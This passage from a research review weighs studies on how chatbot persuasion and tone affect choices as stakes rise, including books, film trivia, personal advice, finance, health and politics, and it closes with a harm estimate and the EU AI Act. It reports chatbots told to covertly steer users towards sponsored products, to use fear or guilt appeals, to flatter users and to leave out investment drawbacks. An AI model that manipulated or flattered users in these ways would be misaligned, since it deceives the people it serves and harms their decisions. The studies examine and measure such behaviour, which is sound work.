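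Under the elaboration likelihood model, AI's total influence could still grow as stakes rise. In the razor experiment, strong arguments had much more effect on the students who cared. Well-reasoned AI advice could therefore sway people more when they choose a pension than when they choose a novel, even if its tone swayed them less.

### Steering people towards a book

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in money at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Advertising revenue gives companies a reason to make their chatbots favour some products. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) had already shown that a GPT-4 assistant could influence which product people chose.

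Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured AI's influence on product choice with 2,012 US e-book readers. Each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so these were no better or worse on average than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models.

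The last column of the table shows how well people spotted the promotion. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias, and the column gives the average score.

| How people looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
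| Chatbot showing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to this chatbot said they had noticed any bias. The labels made no significant difference to what people chose.

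Tone may have contributed. When the chatbot was told to persuade, it used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. But it also wrote roughly 67 more words about each sponsored book, tailored its descriptions to the user, and added warnings to its descriptions of other books.

Salvi and colleagues estimated how strongly each tactic predicted the choice of a sponsored book. Warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them were the strongest predictors, followed by personalisation. Emotional praise did not predict the choice, but nearly every sponsored book received some, so there was almost no variation to analyse. The models also adapted their tactics to each conversation, so none of these associations shows what caused people's choices. To isolate tone, researchers would have to describe every book in the same detail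 and vary only the enthusiasm.

Very little was at stake. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for $1, and between 61% and 70% of each group did, so most people valued their book at less than a dollar. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep their book as everyone else, although the share who kept it fell by about 5 points once they learned that the chatbot had steered them.

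Users may be able to protect themselves with a short request, such as asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that this can nearly eliminate sponsored recommendations. A table leaves less room for gushing praise, but also less room for lopsided descriptions. Its experiments tested AI models and did not measure what people chose.

### Paying people to be right

A better way to study stakes is to keep the task the same and change what people can win or lose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports three experiments that did this, with about 2,500 people in total. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to AI advice, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong. Half the participants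 won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while the rest had no money at stake.

In the first of these experiments, people asked the AI about an average of 4.93 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.44 when it wasn't. In the next, which reminded people of the money before every question, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. People with access to the AI also gave more correct answers when money was at stake (17% compared with 10% in the first experiment, and 16% compared with 11% in the next).

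The AI therefore had less influence when money was at stake, but even then, people with access to it were right only about half as often as people without it. The incentive was only ten cents, and a larger one might have made people more cautious.

In Johnson's experiment with the invented bone disease, by contrast, higher stakes made people rely more on the AI's wrong diagnoses, though the effect was fairly small. Both results may be right. Someone who has seen a film can check the AI's answer against their memory, and someone who hasn't can decline to answer. The people diagnosing the disease had no memories of it to check against.

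Neither experiment varied tone. The film questions would suit a test of tone, because researchers could give the same answers in a warm or neutral style and change nothing else. If the prediction is right, the warm style should increase agreement with the AI mainly when no money is at stake.

### Advice on health, careers and relationships

People often ask chatbots about problems that matter much more to them than a film. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 people by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed its advice, compared with about 60% of the control group.

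Among people who had discussed health, 73% followed the advice, compared with 71% for relationships and 65% for careers. The rate also varied with the problem's severity, which the researchers measured by combining participants' own ratings with an AI model's assessment of the conversation. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems, while 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe followed it.

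AI models graded the stakes of each recommended action by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes, and this rate did not differ reliably from the rate for low-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences. But the estimated trend was slightly downward (95% interval −0.17 to 0.01), so people may have been somewhat more cautious when more was at stake.

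The trial did not assign people to problems with different stakes, so other differences could hide or mimic an effect of stakes. Someone might agree that they should change careers but still not have done it three weeks later, while someone else might have planned to see a doctor before GPT-4o suggested it. Because no group had the same problems without AI advice, the 75% doesn't show how many people the AI persuaded to do something new. The figure is also self-reported.

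In an exploratory analysis of the trial, people were more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice if it had flattered them more. A broader measure of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, had no clear relationship with following advice. Flattery is a form of warmth, so the first result is a hint that tone matters, but people who already liked the chatbot may have prompted more flattery. Checking whether flattery predicts following advice less strongly when the stakes are high would test the elaboration likelihood model's prediction more closely, though the result would still be a correlation.

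### An extroverted financial adviser

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared an extroverted, agreeable AI adviser with a more reserved, conscientious one. The 31 participants played investors with set preferences. Each participant discussed four stocks with each adviser and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in them.

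The researchers compared these rankings with a financial expert's. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the average match was 0.12 after participants talked to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after they talked to the conscientious one. Yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7, p = 0.005).

In Takayanagi and colleagues' study, emotional trust across all participants was nearly the same for the two advisers (5.15 and 5.04, p = 0.600). It was significantly higher for the extroverted adviser only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71, p = 0.034). Their broader conclusion, that people trusted the extroverted adviser more although it gave worse guidance, needs qualifying on both trust and guidance.

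The gap in guidance may also be due to chance, and the paper gives no significance test for it. With only four stocks, random rankings can match the expert's very well or very badly. If everyone had ranked the stocks at random, the difference between the two averages would have had a standard error of about 0.15, roughly the size of the gap.

The advisers also gave different information. The extroverted one emphasized an investment's strengths and left out serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one was more balanced. If the extroverted adviser's users did choose worse stocks, the missing drawbacks could be the reason, even if tone had no effect. Such omissions are also a problem for companies that give their chatbots cheerful personalities, because even a careful reader can't weigh a risk that the chatbot never mentions.

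### Policy, finance and health in one study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used similar methods in three areas, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then argued for one side. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave the other only the goal. A control group read cards with one-sided information.

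The paper reports its results mainly as odds ratios. The odds of switching sides are the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't. Each ratio is the odds after talking to a chatbot divided by the odds after reading the cards on the same topic. The table covers people who started on the opposite side, and its percentages are calculated from the published figures.

| Switched sides after | Policy | Finance | Health |
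|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| Chatbot given only the goal | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| Chatbot told to manipulate | 49% | 65% | 55% |
| Odds ratio, manipulative chatbot against cards | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |

By odds ratio, the manipulative chatbot had the least influence on health, but more people switched sides after talking to it about health than about policy. The odds ratio for health is low partly because the cards were so persuasive on that topic, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. The odds ratios therefore don't show whether people are more cautious about AI advice on health.

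Akbulut and colleagues call all three areas high-stakes, but participants could lose only a small bonus of a few dollars or less, so the areas don't represent three levels of stakes. In the finance task, 62% of those who had talked to the manipulative chatbot put some of an extra bonus into their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. The chatbots had no significant effect on donations to a policy campaign or on paying for a trial of the supplement.

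Manipulative techniques seem to have added little in the policy task. The chatbot told to manipulate used at least one in 30% of its replies and the other chatbot did in 9%, yet the two changed about the same number of people's minds. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people's views less. This doesn't show that appealing to fear makes advice less persuasive, because the chatbot may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. An appeal to fear can also exaggerate a danger, which changes the content of the advice as well as its tone.

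### Facts and political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, and involved 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to persuade people in one of eight ways, which included telling stories, appealing to moral values and presenting facts and evidence. The basic instruction, used for comparison, was simply to be as persuasive as possible.

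The instruction to give facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences. Across the eight approaches, the models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

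These results suggest that AI persuades people mainly through what it says, but the number of claims could itself be a peripheral cue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives some support to this idea, because the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This doesn't settle which route people took, since inaccurate claims can also persuade people who think carefully but don't know the facts. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

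Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. That fits the central route better, although cue-based change can sometimes last too.

Their study cannot rule out an effect of tone, because the researchers did not compare warm and neutral versions of the same facts. Asking a model for a story instead of facts changes both its wording and the reasons it gives. The best instruction beat the basic one by only 2.3 points, and a friendly tone could add about a point to either and go undetected in this design.

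### Convincing advice and unchanged donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT, others with another participant, and the rest had no adviser.

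People found ChatGPT's advice more convincing than the human advice and rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy, both by about 0.9 standard deviations. But those who had talked to ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. None of these differences in giving was statistically significant. The effect of AI advice could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of £1, so the experiment does not rule out an effect.

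ChatGPT may not have pushed people in any particular direction. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also approved of what people were already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser that mostly agrees with someone's plan is unlikely to change it, however convincing the adviser seems.

This is another reason to be cautious about experiments, such as the transport one, that measure only what people think of a chatbot's tone. People might rate a pleasant, agreeable style highly because they like being agreed with, but not change their decisions.

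### When small effects add up

None of these studies shows how the effect of tone changes with stakes. But even if tone matters only for small decisions, it could do more harm there than a larger influence on serious ones, because people make so many small decisions. A rough estimate of the harm is:

harm = number of decisions × share that AI changes for the worse × average cost of a wrong choice

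Suppose a chatbot steers people towards inferior products as effectively as the persuasive chatbot steered them towards sponsored books, changing 34 purchases in 100, and that each wrong choice costs $2. Suppose also that its influence on mortgages is a tenth as large but that a wrong mortgage costs $5,000. Someone who makes one small purchase a week with its help, and takes out one mortgage in ten years, can expect these losses:

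| | Small purchases | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Share changed for the worse | 34% | 3.4% |
| Cost of a wrong choice | $2 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss per decision | $0.68 | $170 |
| Decisions in ten years | 520 | 1 |
| **Expected loss in ten years** | **$354** | **$170** |

The small purchases cause more total harm than the mortgage once there are more than 250 of them for each mortgage. With one purchase a month, the expected loss from purchases would be about $82, which is less than the expected loss from the mortgage.

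Tone accounts for only part of a chatbot's influence, so its share of the harm would be smaller. Suppose a warm tone leads to a worse choice in 2% of purchases and 0.2% of mortgages. The expected losses are then 4 cents per purchase and $10 per mortgage, so it still takes 250 purchases to match the loss from one mortgage. But if tone affects 2% of both, the expected loss per mortgage is $100, and it takes 2,500 purchases to match it. Where a company or regulator should look for harm therefore depends heavily on whether tone matters less at high stakes.

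The other numbers are also uncertain. The $2 cost would be too high for the book experiment, where most people preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. Tone also does harm only when it gets people to follow bad advice, and it helps them when the advice is good. In the AI Security Institute's trial, Luettgau and colleagues judged only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages potentially harmful. If warmth makes a chatbot less persuasive, as it seemed to in the flood study, it would reduce the harm from bad advice.

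The number of decisions is also easy to overestimate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Even after the researchers added prompts to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

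An estimate of political harm should therefore count only the conversations in which politics comes up, not everyone who uses the chatbot. Chatbots have more chances to influence purchases, because users bring up products on their own. About 23% of US consumers made a purchase with AI's help in December 2025, according to figures that Salvi and colleagues cite.

Adding up dollars also leaves out how losses affect people. A person who loses $5,000 might lose their home, while 2,500 people who each lose $2 may never notice. Someone who gives more weight to severe losses would worry more about mortgages than someone who compares only the totals.

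### The EU's ban on manipulation

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Losing $2 on a disappointing book is unlikely to count as significant harm to the buyer. But if a million people each lose $2, they lose as much in total as 400 people who each lose $5,000.

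A regulator could argue that many small losses add up to significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues study harms below the legal threshold for a related reason, noting that slight harm to individuals may add up to serious harm to society.

Even then, a warm tone might not count as a banned technique, because it isn't hidden from users and ChatGPT lets them turn it down. Covertly steering people towards sponsored books looks closer to what the ban describes, but buyers who never noticed the steering are unlikely to complain, and nobody can tell from a single purchase what they would otherwise have bought. To show that a tone had harmed buyers, a regulator would probably need an experiment comparing the choices people make when they get the same recommendations with and without that tone.
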